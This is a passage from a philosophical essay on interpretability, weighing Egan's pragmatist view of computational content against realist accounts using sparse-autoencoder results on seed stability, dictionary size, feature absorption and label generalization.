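Shagrir connects the gate to two touch sensors and a robot arm. In one arrangement, a sensor sends a high voltage when something touches it, and the arm moves if either sensor is touched. We would explain this by saying the gate computes OR. In the other arrangement, touch produces a low voltage and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched, so we would say the gate computes AND. The gate is physically the same in both, so something outside it must make the difference. Shagrir says the voltages represent touch, and this content determines which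 function the gate computes. If he's right and content is a gloss, the computation is partly a gloss too.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that outside facts make the difference, but she says they are facts about wiring rather than meaning, namely which voltage arrives when something touches a sensor. How the gate responds to that voltage is internal to the gate. Once we have specified all this, she says, nothing indeterminate remains for content to resolve.

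The wiring does explain the arm's movements without any appeal to content. But it doesn't force us to choose OR. In the first arrangement, we can say that the arm moves if the left sensor *or* the right one is touched. We can equally say that it stays still if the left sensor is untouched *and* the right one is untouched. Writing *L* and *R* for touch on the left and right, logic guarantees that these come to the same thing:

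$$\neg(L \lor R) = \neg L \land \neg R$$

Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that adding machinery can't remove the choice between readings. If we attach an inverter, which turns high voltage into low and low into high, the combined device computes NOT-OR on one reading and NOT-AND on the other. An inverter on its own computes negation on both readings, so we know its function but still can't say which voltage stands for "true". The alternative readings don't have to be mathematical. A device that adds numbers from 1 to 9 also computes a function on American presidents. When it adds 7 and 9 to get 16, it maps Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, to Lincoln, the sixteenth.

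Facchin uses this point against Egan. Egan rejects real cognitive content partly because natural facts don't single out one content, but they don't single out one mathematical content either, and she keeps that. Nor can she treat this as harmless by putting mathematical content in the gloss, because she has made it part of the theory proper.

The network that adds modulo 113 has the same problem. Suppose we reinterpret each token by multiplying its number by 5 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. The token for 100 then stands for 48, the token for 50 stands for 24, and the token for 37 stands for 72. Given the tokens for 100 and 50, the network outputs the token for 37. Since 48 + 24 is 72, it still adds correctly on this interpretation. Any multiplier from 1 to 112 works, which gives 112 interpretations of one network.

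Facchin has found a real indeterminacy, but it matters less than he thinks because we can translate each interpretation into the others without loss. Suppose Shagrir's gate breaks and gives a low output when the left input is high and the right one is low. On the OR reading, it has turned "true, false" into "false", which is an error. On the AND reading, it has turned "false, true" into "true", which is also an error. Every fault and every movement of the arm is the same on both readings. Choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, whereas choosing between the rival contents of the frog's state changes what counts as a mistake by the frog.

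Egan can therefore accept that mathematical content is partly a matter of convenience, and she does. In her précis she says there is little point in asking whether a structure really represents a particular vector, and that all attribution of content, including mathematical content, has a pragmatic rationale. She concedes more in an exchange below Kirchhoff's *Author’s Reply to Frances Egan*. Kirchhoff supports his charge of idealization by comparing Marr's filter to the ideal gas law, which sets the forces between molecules to zero though real molecules exert them. He also objects that if a system computes only "under an interpretive lens", it does not really compute. Egan asks what more there could be to computing a function than having a causal organization that someone can interpret as computing it. She adds that realism about vehicles doesn't depend on the answer, because the vehicles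 are the neurons or other structures involved in the process, and without them nothing would explain the ability.

### When the grouping itself is open

Shagrir mentions another kind of indeterminacy, which is more serious for Egan because it affects the vehicles. Her realization function groups many physical states into one vehicle, and there may be several ways to group them.

Suppose a device has three voltage levels, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The device computes OR if we count both medium and high as "true", and AND if we count only high as "true". Our choice of grouping also determines what counts as an error. If a fault makes the output low when one input is high and the other is low, the device has made an error under the OR grouping, because the output should have been medium. Under the AND grouping, the output is still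 correct because medium and low both count as "false".

Egan can answer that vehicles are groups of states that play the same part in the system's workings. If the device controls an arm that moves the same way at medium voltage as at high, medium belongs with high, regardless of what anyone finds convenient. This is a good answer when the next component responds to the three levels in only two ways. If the arm moves at half speed at medium voltage, neither two-way grouping is correct, and we should keep all three levels separate.

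How well a feature label fits often depends on where researchers draw the line between "active" and "inactive". The bridge feature, for example, has a graded value. If later layers respond in proportion to that value, only the researchers are dividing it into active and inactive. They would then be simplifying a graded vehicle, not inventing one. Whether the direction itself is an invention depends on other evidence.

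### Finding the same vehicle twice

Scientists usually trust that something is real if they can find it again at other times, in other places and with other instruments. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that neuroscientists can't yet do this for vehicles because they don't know what would make two patterns the same. Some researchers genetically modify animals so that active neurons glow green, and they treat the glowing cells as a unit. But the vehicle might be the arrangement of those cells, the connections between active and inactive cells, or the cells' links to other areas. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since connections differ between brains and change from moment to moment within one brain.

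Neuroscientists avoid this problem by coarse-graining, which means ignoring some of the variation. They smooth the record of a cell's spikes, average over a group of animals, or count the percentage of cells active in a region. Patterns then become easy to re-identify. Mace objects that coarse-graining may discard details the brain uses, or lump together patterns the brain keeps apart, so that researchers partly manufacture the thing they re-identify. She thinks the practice is acceptable as neuroscience, but that it doesn't establish that the vehicles are real.

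Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, applies this to the physical traces of memories. Scientists have proposed molecules, synapses and groups of neurons as the vehicles. They don't know where the boundaries of any candidate lie or which candidate is right. Mace describes both as gaps in our knowledge, but thinks they are a good reason to be pragmatists about vehicles. But ignorance is a reason to withhold belief in a particular vehicle, not to think that our interests help to make it what it is. If memories are stored in synapses, they were stored there before anybody could distinguish synapses from molecules as candidates.

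Rosa Cao defends a pragmatism that doesn't depend on ignorance. On her view, something is a representation if researchers can identify it, re-identify it, and manipulate it to get the effects they expect from a representation in that setting. A candidate is always relative to a probe, a method of picking it out. The requirement that manipulation work excludes arbitrary groupings. In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, she says that neuroscientists may keep using the word for things that have little to do with mental representation, as long as nobody equivocates between the two. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Mace and Roskies also list as a pragmatist, regards talk of representations as a way to simplify the brain and relate its activity to the distant world.

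The bridge feature largely meets Cao's conditions. The autoencoder picks it out in any passage, and steering with it has the expected effect. Cao could accept it as a representation relative to that autoencoder. Egan also requires the vehicle to have its causal role in Claude whether or not anyone trains an autoencoder.

Steering alone can't establish that a feature is a unit Claude uses. Adding a vector in almost any direction changes the activations, and a large enough vector is likely to change the output. A direction halfway between the bridge feature and some unrelated feature would probably have effects too, but nobody would call it such a unit.

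Researchers can at least investigate the question properly in trained networks. Mace points out that nobody can hold the rest of a brain steady while changing one part. In a network, researchers can record every activation exactly and change one while holding the others fixed. They can also repeat the search for features as often as their resources allow and check whether they find the same ones.

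### Training the same autoencoder again

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the activations of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the seed, a number that determines the random initial weights.

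To compare the results, they needed to pair up the features, because each autoencoder lists its features in an arbitrary order. They measured how closely two directions agree by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.96. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to give every feature in one autoencoder its own partner in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and called a feature shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This standard is demanding because two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

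Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features got poor labels, as we might expect if they were noise, but others got good ones. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. That feature's assigned partner in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. So a convincing label doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature.

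Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. This sounds like Cao's position, but a realist can say that a model has many more real features than any dictionary can hold, and that each run finds a different selection of them. If so, the differences between runs don't show that the features depend on the observer.

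If this were the whole explanation, larger dictionaries should agree more, because each would cover more of the same stock of features. Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. But agreement rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from features that the autoencoders had not yet learned properly. More data may not fully solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the benefits of more data taper off, and that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

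How many features two training runs share also depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose got most of their results with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values on each token and sets the others to zero. Runs shared more features when the autoencoders used ReLU and a penalty on activity, and in earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of this kind, more than 90% of features were shared. Templeton and colleagues also used ReLU and a penalty to find the bridge feature, which is encouraging, but their dictionary of 34 million features was hundreds of times larger than the ones in these tests. We therefore can't tell from the seed experiments whether another run on Claude would produce a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

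Paulo and Belrose's results also don't show that the two autoencoders disagree about what information Claude or Pythia contains. We can give the same position in a city by its distance north and east of the station, or by its distance north-east and north-west. If the streets run diagonally, though, the diagonal distances are better for explaining how people get around, and that is a fact about the city. A realist about features needs something in the network that corresponds to the streets. The obvious candidate is the way later layers respond, because a direction that they treat as a unit has a causal role that other directions lack. Paulo and Belrose compared the directions with one another, but not with what later layers do.

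Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed Archetypal SAE, a dictionary design meant to produce more stable features in large vision models. If such methods succeed, the seed results will turn out to reflect a weakness of the earlier autoencoders. But stability wouldn't be enough to establish realism, because a method that imposed the same arbitrary division on every network would also be stable.

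### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also choose how many features a dictionary has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size gives the correct list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, the researchers trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2. They then inserted single features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Sometimes the smaller autoencoder then reproduced the activations more accurately, so the added feature had supplied something it lacked. In other cases it reproduced them less accurately, because the added feature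 duplicated information the smaller dictionary already covered. When the researchers used such features to replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of adding them, accuracy improved on average.

The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete. This does not threaten realism about vehicles, since a short list can leave out real things. The larger dictionaries raise a harder problem, because some of their features seem to be compounds. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, such as "blue square".

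The penalty on activity favours the combinations. If blue is the direction (1, 0) and square is (0, 1), a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). The smaller dictionary reproduces this with two features, each with a value of 1, for a total activity of 2. The larger one reproduces it with a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71), with a value of about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. The autoencoder will therefore learn "blue square" if it has room, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

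Leask and colleagues looked for compounds in real dictionaries by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a feature labelled "Einstein" into parts with labels including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend picking the size that suits the task, though they remain uncertain whether canonical units exist.

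This result supports the pragmatist more than any other network result does. Researchers want sparse features partly because they are easier to read, and this preference helps determine whether a dictionary has one feature for Einstein or several that represent him in combination. Their interests therefore affect the proposed vehicle as well as its name. If the bridge feature breaks down in the same way into "bridge", "San Francisco" and "landmark", Templeton and colleagues could have got a different vehicle by choosing another dictionary size or sparsity penalty.

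Still, having parts doesn't make something unreal. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and we need all three to explain what happens in a chemistry lab. "Einstein" could be a real unit if some later step responds to the whole combination and not to its parts. For example, the model may need it to predict "relativity", which it shouldn't predict for every famous German scientist. The parts could be real units too, if other steps use them. A network may have vehicles at several levels, as Egan's account allows, and a flat list of features would then be the wrong way to describe it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) continues to search for units that don't break down further, while *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing features conceal redundancy and multiple meanings.

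### Features that stay silent when they should fire

The same preference for low activity can also create what look like mistakes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for absorption*. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general feature for words that start with the letter L and a specific feature for the token "lion". Both ought to be active on "lion", but the specific feature may prevent the general one from firing. As with the blue square, if the direction for "lion" already includes the part that signals an initial L, the autoencoder reduces activity by leaving the general feature at zero.

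The activation for "lion" still contains the information that the word starts with L, and later layers can use it, but somebody who reads only the feature labels will think the model failed to detect it. The error is in the dictionary's description of the model, not in the model. This matters for content realism, which takes misrepresentation to be a fact about the network. Before anyone treats a feature's failure to fire as Claude's mistake, they have to rule out that another feature has absorbed the case.

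Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason different seeds give different features, partly because longer training makes absorption worse but makes the features more similar across seeds. They found no absorption in their own autoencoders, though they warn that the existing test may not suit the part of the network they studied. Absorption and dependence on the seed are therefore probably separate problems, and solving one may not solve the other.

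### Good labels for an untrained network

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers that had learned nothing because their weights were still random. The resulting features scored about as high on automated measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers.

Even a random transformer gives each token its own vector, and later layers with random weights don't completely scramble the differences. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active on "lion", and an explainer will correctly label it "the word lion", but the label describes a regularity in the text that the random network only preserves.

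Neither side in the debate about content can justify such a label, even though it scores well. On Shea's account, the feature has no content because training has not stabilized any outcome, so the random network has no task functions. On Egan's, the label has nothing to gloss because the network can't predict anything, so there is no ability to explain. A high score on tests like detection is therefore weak evidence that a trained network uses a feature for anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes this further and examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines at all.

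However, the result doesn't affect all the evidence for the bridge feature equally. A random network could connect the bridge's English name with its Greek name or a photograph only by coincidence, whereas Claude had to learn these connections. The feature's response to different languages and to pictures is therefore much better evidence that training produced it than any score for how well the label predicts its activity on English text. The steering results also support this, because a network with random weights would produce gibberish whatever feature we amplified.

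### How to recognize a vehicle in a network

All these experiments test one method for finding features. If the method gives unstable results, the units it identifies may be artefacts, but the network may still have real units that a better method would find. The network that adds modulo 113 shows that this is possible, because Nanda and colleagues found its vehicles without a sparse autoencoder, by analysing the weights and the steps of the calculation.

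Mace quotes four conditions that Shea proposed in 2007 for vehicles in artificial networks, and the cosines and sines in the adding network fit them well. A vehicle should capture some property of the mechanism by which the network performs its task, and the network uses the cosines and sines to compute the angle of the sum. It should abstract from particular weights and patterns of activation, and the same cosine could be spread over different neurons. Different networks trained on the same task should be able to share it. Another network might use other frequencies, but it could still turn numbers into angles and combine them by the same identities. Finally, it should help explain correct performance on new examples, and the trigonometry explains why the network can add pairs of numbers missing from its training data.

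These conditions also answer part of Mace's complaint about coarse-graining. We can ignore which neurons carry a cosine because the rest of the calculation works the same way whichever neurons they are. That reason comes from how the network operates, so it would hold for any researcher who wanted to explain the addition, whatever their other interests. Mace's complaint still applies wherever nobody knows the later steps, as with most features in large models.

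Some evidence suggests that vehicles also carry over between larger networks. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that superposition, the packing of many features into fewer dimensions, makes networks look less alike than they are. If so, some failures to find the same feature in two networks come from comparing activity in which features are still mixed together, and agreement should improve as methods for separating them improve.

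Two experiments on the Golden Gate Bridge feature (34M/31164353) would be especially informative. Researchers could train new autoencoders on the same layer of Claude with different seeds, sizes and penalties, and see whether a similar direction recurs. They could also make small changes to Claude's activity along that direction and nearby ones, at values that occur in ordinary text, and measure how the later layers respond. If the direction recurs and the later layers are especially sensitive to it, Egan can fairly count it as a vehicle. If its position shifts with every setting and the later layers respond to neighbouring directions in much the same way, Cao's description would be more accurate, and the feature would be a unit only relative to the autoencoder that found it.

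## Whether a feature has one correct label

Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge feature does well in both of those experiments, and everyone accepts the direction as a unit that Claude uses. Researchers could still disagree about how to label it. A content realist expects the facts about the feature's causes, effects and training to eventually rule out all but one label. Egan expects several labels to fit all the facts, so the choice between them can depend only on a researcher's purposes.

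### Two labels for the same firings

Much can depend on the choice. In an invented example, a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages that someone has sorted by subject.

| Subject of the passage | Passages | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Another San Francisco landmark | 120 | 22 | 98 |
| Neither | 9,800 | 2 | 9,798 |

If the label is "Golden Gate Bridge", 24 of the firings are false alarms and the feature misses 4 passages. If the label is "San Francisco landmark", there are only 2 false alarms but 102 misses. On each of the 120 passages about other landmarks, the feature is right under one label and wrong under the other. For instance, when it fires on a passage about Alcatraz, that is a false alarm under the narrow label but correct under the broad one.

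"Golden Gate Bridge" is the better label by number of errors, with 28 against 104 for "San Francisco landmark". But "San Francisco landmark" does better on a test that gives equal weight to the passages where the feature fires and those where it doesn't. It is true of 98% of the passages where the feature fires and false of 99% of the others, for an average of 98.5%. "Golden Gate Bridge" is true of 76% of the passages where the feature fires and false of nearly all the others, for an average of about 88%. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues on a bias of this kind in detection tests. Ma and colleagues correct for it by adding similar passages to expose labels that are too broad.

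A realist shouldn't rely on either score. A label that listed every case ("the bridge in these 76 passages, another landmark in these 22, and these 2 oddities") would have no errors, but it would also make it impossible for the feature to be wrong, which is the disjunction problem again.

The strongest activations may not separate the two labels either. If the 30 strongest firings are all on passages about the bridge, both labels fit all 30, because the bridge is a San Francisco landmark, and an explainer given only those passages has no evidence against either label. The weak activations do separate the labels, but whether they count as firings depends on the threshold researchers choose. Suppose the 22 firings on other landmarks are the feature's weakest. If we raise the threshold just enough to exclude them, "Golden Gate Bridge" has 2 false alarms and 4 misses, while "San Francisco landmark"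 has 2 false alarms and 124 misses.

### Labels that change with the passages

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a neuron's label can depend on the text researchers use. The team studied BERT, an early Google language model, using more than 600,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and a set of online novels. For each neuron they examined, they looked at the ten sentences from a given source that activated it most.

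On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to be about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Other neurons also varied by source, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources.

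Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the randomly chosen sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions in BERT's activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a subject. Each source of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction have a different subject when they come from a different source.

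The three readings of neuron 221 don't fit the facts equally well, since each fails as soon as somebody tries another source, so this isn't the indeterminacy Egan has in mind. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have a wrong label and no way of knowing it. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another found 23 in 40. They all had the same task, so the difference seems to come from their habits rather than their explanatory purposes.

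Bolukbasi and colleagues then divided the sentences from each source into five groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and counted how often common words occurred in each group. On the Quora questions, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Within a single source, between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four sources, but even that would almost never happen by chance if the sources were independent. Some neurons therefore have a stable relation to certain words, which researchers may overlook if they read only the top ten sentences.

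Labels for sparse autoencoder features still have this weakness, in a milder form. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested them with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one into the other letter by letter without changing the wording or meaning. Karne took 300 sentences and looked for features in Google's Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English version and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject rather than a language or style. The miss rate is how often such a feature did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

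| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne concludes that such labels describe how features behave on the kinds of text the model has seen most. The figures may overstate the problem, because Karne recorded only the features active on a sentence's last token and would have missed a feature that fired only earlier. A related feature may also have fired instead.

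We could change the label to "Olympic athletes, in common languages and scripts". This would predict the feature's activity better, and the feature's inactivity on Cyrillic text would no longer count as a wrong prediction. But a realist has a reason to keep the shorter label. If the feature helps Gemma predict text about athletes, it does so because of the text's subject, not its alphabet. The inactivity on Cyrillic would then be a failure of Gemma's training, and revising the label would only hide it.

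### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Labels can also differ because some researchers look at the text that activates a feature and others look at how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about business and finance. When they amplified it, the model produced more text about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature promotes "war" in expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither finding would suggest alone.

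They compared the usual method, which labels a feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, with two methods based on outputs. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that normally produces the model's next-token scores, and the explainer describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short prompts, and the explainer describes the tokens whose scores change most.

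Each description then faced two tests. For the input test, another model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge received three sets of text that the model had written, one with this feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

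Descriptions based on inputs usually did better on the input test, while those based on outputs usually did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from the usual method passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the matrix method. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2, descriptions from the usual method passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for the matrix method. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests.

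Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 cases the two were similar. In 23 they covered complementary aspects, as with the war feature, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input description. In the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation. One of these features responded to mentions of notable places, organizations and events, but its output description was about self-reflection and purpose.

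For most of these features, the input and output descriptions don't conflict. A doorbell button responds to a finger and makes a bell ring, and both descriptions are true. Researchers will want the output description for steering a model and the input description for monitoring it. Egan is right that purposes guide this choice, but researchers with different purposes can accept both descriptions.

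A realist who wants a single accuracy condition has to find one that connects a feature's causes to its effects. For the war feature, the condition might be that the text is about a kind of competition people call a war. Nobody has found such a condition for the 13 features whose descriptions seemed unrelated. Their descriptions may be poor, or the features may combine several things or have no content.

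### Missing and shared labels

Some features have no label because nobody has found a passage that activates them. These "dead" features make up as much as 29% of some of Gemma 2's dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them, worked out which tokens each would promote or suppress, and used those tokens to create prompts. Of the residual-stream features, 62% responded to at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those from MLP layers, which process each token separately. Most of the successful prompts needed only a start marker and a single token. Many of these features therefore looked dead because the dataset had no text that activated them, although we learn little from a one-token prompt about what a feature does in ordinary text.

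Other features are active but hard to put into words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention features that track a token's position in the text, which a method based on the model's vocabulary may fail to describe. The cosines in the network that adds modulo 113 have no everyday name either, but a formula describes them exactly. A realist can say that such features have contents for which English has no short phrase. For Egan, they are vehicles without a convenient gloss, and they explain the network's behaviour just as well without one.

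Researchers can easily leave these features out of the evidence. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels, has a model grade each feature on whether its strongest activations share one clear local property. The grading instructions call for caution about vague labels such as "things" or "important words". This is reasonable for finding good examples of labelled features, but if researchers keep only the features with high grades, they can't use those features to show that features usually have one correct label.

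McCann describes the opposite problem, in which many features share one label. Researchers had labelled 722 features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M by hand, using only 235 different phrases. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns", and these came from 18 layers. Many features in the collection concern grammatical number, so its labels probably overlap more than those in a typical dictionary. The researchers' notes include details that the short label leaves out. Some of the "plural nouns" features were active in algebra or scientific writing, some in several languages, and some predicted the words "are" and "were". Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had notes with hedges such as "mostly" or "except".

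"Plural nouns" can be true of all 101 features without being the most informative label for any of them. McCann proposes to test for this by having a judge use the label to tell passages that activate only one feature from passages that activate only a similar one. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time, even if the label scores very well on ordinary detection. McCann hasn't yet run the test, but it could help researchers choose between a vague label and a precise one based on evidence rather than taste.

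### What training rewards

Shea thinks a feature's content is the condition that explains, without relying on a further correlation, how the feature contributes to the system's success. None of the scores so far measures this. To apply his test to the invented feature, we need to know how the feature affects the model's predictions.

Suppose it raises the scores of words like "suspension" and "orange". On each passage about the bridge where it fires, this reduces the loss by 0.5. On each passage about another landmark, it increases the loss by 0.2, because such words rarely follow. If we ignore the two odd passages, the total reduction is

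$$76 \times 0.5 - 22 \times 0.2 = 33.6$$

Training would keep this feature because it fires on passages about the bridge, even though it also fires on passages about other landmarks. By Shea's test, "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore the correct label, and the 22 firings on other landmarks are mistakes.

Now suppose the feature raises the scores of "San Francisco" and "tourists" instead, and that this reduces the loss by 0.3 on every landmark passage where it fires:

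$$98 \times 0.3 = 29.4$$

Most of the reduction, 22.8, still comes from passages about the bridge. But they help because they concern a San Francisco landmark, just as the passages about Alcatraz do. The broader label is now correct, and the feature misses more than half of the passages it should fire on.

The feature fires on exactly the same passages in both versions, so no evidence about its inputs could decide between them. The versions differ in what the later layers do and in what training rewarded. These facts don't depend on why anyone is studying the feature, so neither does the label that Shea's test favours in these two cases.

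The way a network uses a feature may not always favour a single label. One later step might use the feature to predict "orange" and another to predict "San Francisco". The narrow label would then be correct for one use and the broad label for the other. That is awkward for someone who wants a single name for the feature, but the correct label would still depend on how the network uses the feature, not on a researcher's interests.

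Researchers also need experiments that can distinguish between the rival labels. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, a common method, cannot do this. The method repeatedly finds directions that predict a property and removes them from the model's activations. Removing the information about the bridge may also remove much of the information about San Francisco landmarks, because the two often occur together. A drop in performance would then be consistent with either label. A better experiment would turn the feature off on passages about Alcatraz alone. If the model's predictions improved, that would support the narrow label, and if they got worse, that would support the broad one.

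### Which disagreements support Egan

Researchers may disagree about a label because they have too little data, because the feature mixes several things, or because even all the facts would not determine one correct label. Only the last reason supports Egan's view.

A shortage of data at least partly explains the readings of neuron 221, and it explains many of the dead features. If researchers who had seen only the 30 strongest activations disagreed over whether to label a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" or "San Francisco landmark", a shortage of data would explain that too. Passages from other sources, weaker activations or evidence about outputs would reduce such disagreements.

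A mixed feature is different, because more data would confirm both labels. For example, a feature might fire on passages about suspension bridges and on passages about the card game bridge, and affect the model's predictions differently in each case. One researcher could call it "suspension bridges" and another "card games", and each would be right about part of its activity. It needs two descriptions. Karne cites PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues that allows several descriptions per feature for this reason. Researchers could also look for two separate directions that together account for the feature's activity and effects, though autoencoders of different sizes may divide the activity differently.

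The facts leave a feature's label open only if two labels fit everything about its inputs, effects and training but differ on some possible case. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "the suspension bridge between San Francisco and Marin County" don't meet this condition, because a passage about one is always about the other.

A better candidate depends on a coincidence in the training text. Suppose the usual facts about the bridge were likely to follow in every passage about it. The label could then be "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" or "text that will continue with the usual facts about the Golden Gate Bridge". If the feature fires on a story in which somebody has painted the bridge blue, it is correct under the first label and mistaken under the second. It's hard to tell which label Shea's test supports. The passages continued as they did because they were about the bridge, but the loss measures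 only how they continued. Training the model on more stories about blue bridges might separate the two conditions, but it would also change the model, so we wouldn't learn what the feature represented before.

Egan can say that a researcher who studies factual knowledge will prefer the first label, that one who studies text prediction will prefer the second, and that nothing besides their research interests could decide between the labels. This may well be right, but nobody has shown that a feature in a large language model is indeterminate in this way. The published disagreements could all be due to missing data or mixed features.

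It may be possible to measure what remains open. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, defines the ambiguity of a representation *R* as

$$H(I\mid R)$$

which is the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation *I* once we know *R*. With ten equally likely interpretations it is about 3.3 bits, and with only one possible interpretation it is zero. Lässig trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and tried to work out from their connections alone which digit each output neuron stood for. This succeeded every time for networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. For ordinary networks it succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, although they performed the task equally well. So two networks can behave alike and still differ in how far their structure narrows down an interpretation.

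However, the interpretations in this experiment were the ten digits, which the researcher had chosen in advance. We can't learn from the result whether a neuron stands for the number three, the numeral "3" or a shape with two curves, and Egan's argument is about choices like these. Shea would also object to reading content from structure alone. Landau and Keren explain his position with Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by accident. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents at first and would acquire them only by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. On this view, if a network got the same weights as a trained network by accident, neither "bridge" nor "landmark" would yet be a correct label for its feature.

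Even if the facts don't settle a feature's label, Egan could still be wrong. Bergman (2024) suggests that theories that base content on function can accept some indeterminacy, and examines how much and what kind. A realist who holds such a theory could say that the bridge feature's content is indeterminate between text about the bridge and text that continues in the usual way, but that it definitely excludes Alcatraz. Our purposes would then determine which English phrase we use for the feature, but the network and its history would still limit which phrases are acceptable.

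## Whether labels explain anything the mathematics leaves out

Even if a feature has exactly one correct label, the label may not explain anything. Egan holds that the theory proper is enough to explain why an organism succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails. If she is right, a finished theory of Claude would not need the words "Golden Gate Bridge", however well they fit the feature.

Her critics have looked for things such a theory leaves out. Matthen thinks it leaves out why people respond as they do to what they see. Facchin thinks it can't explain certain errors by image classifiers, and Heemskerk thinks neuroscientists need content to tell some brain cells apart. Interpretability researchers can test a related claim, because they use labels to predict what a network will do when they change it.

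### Cupping the hands for a sphere

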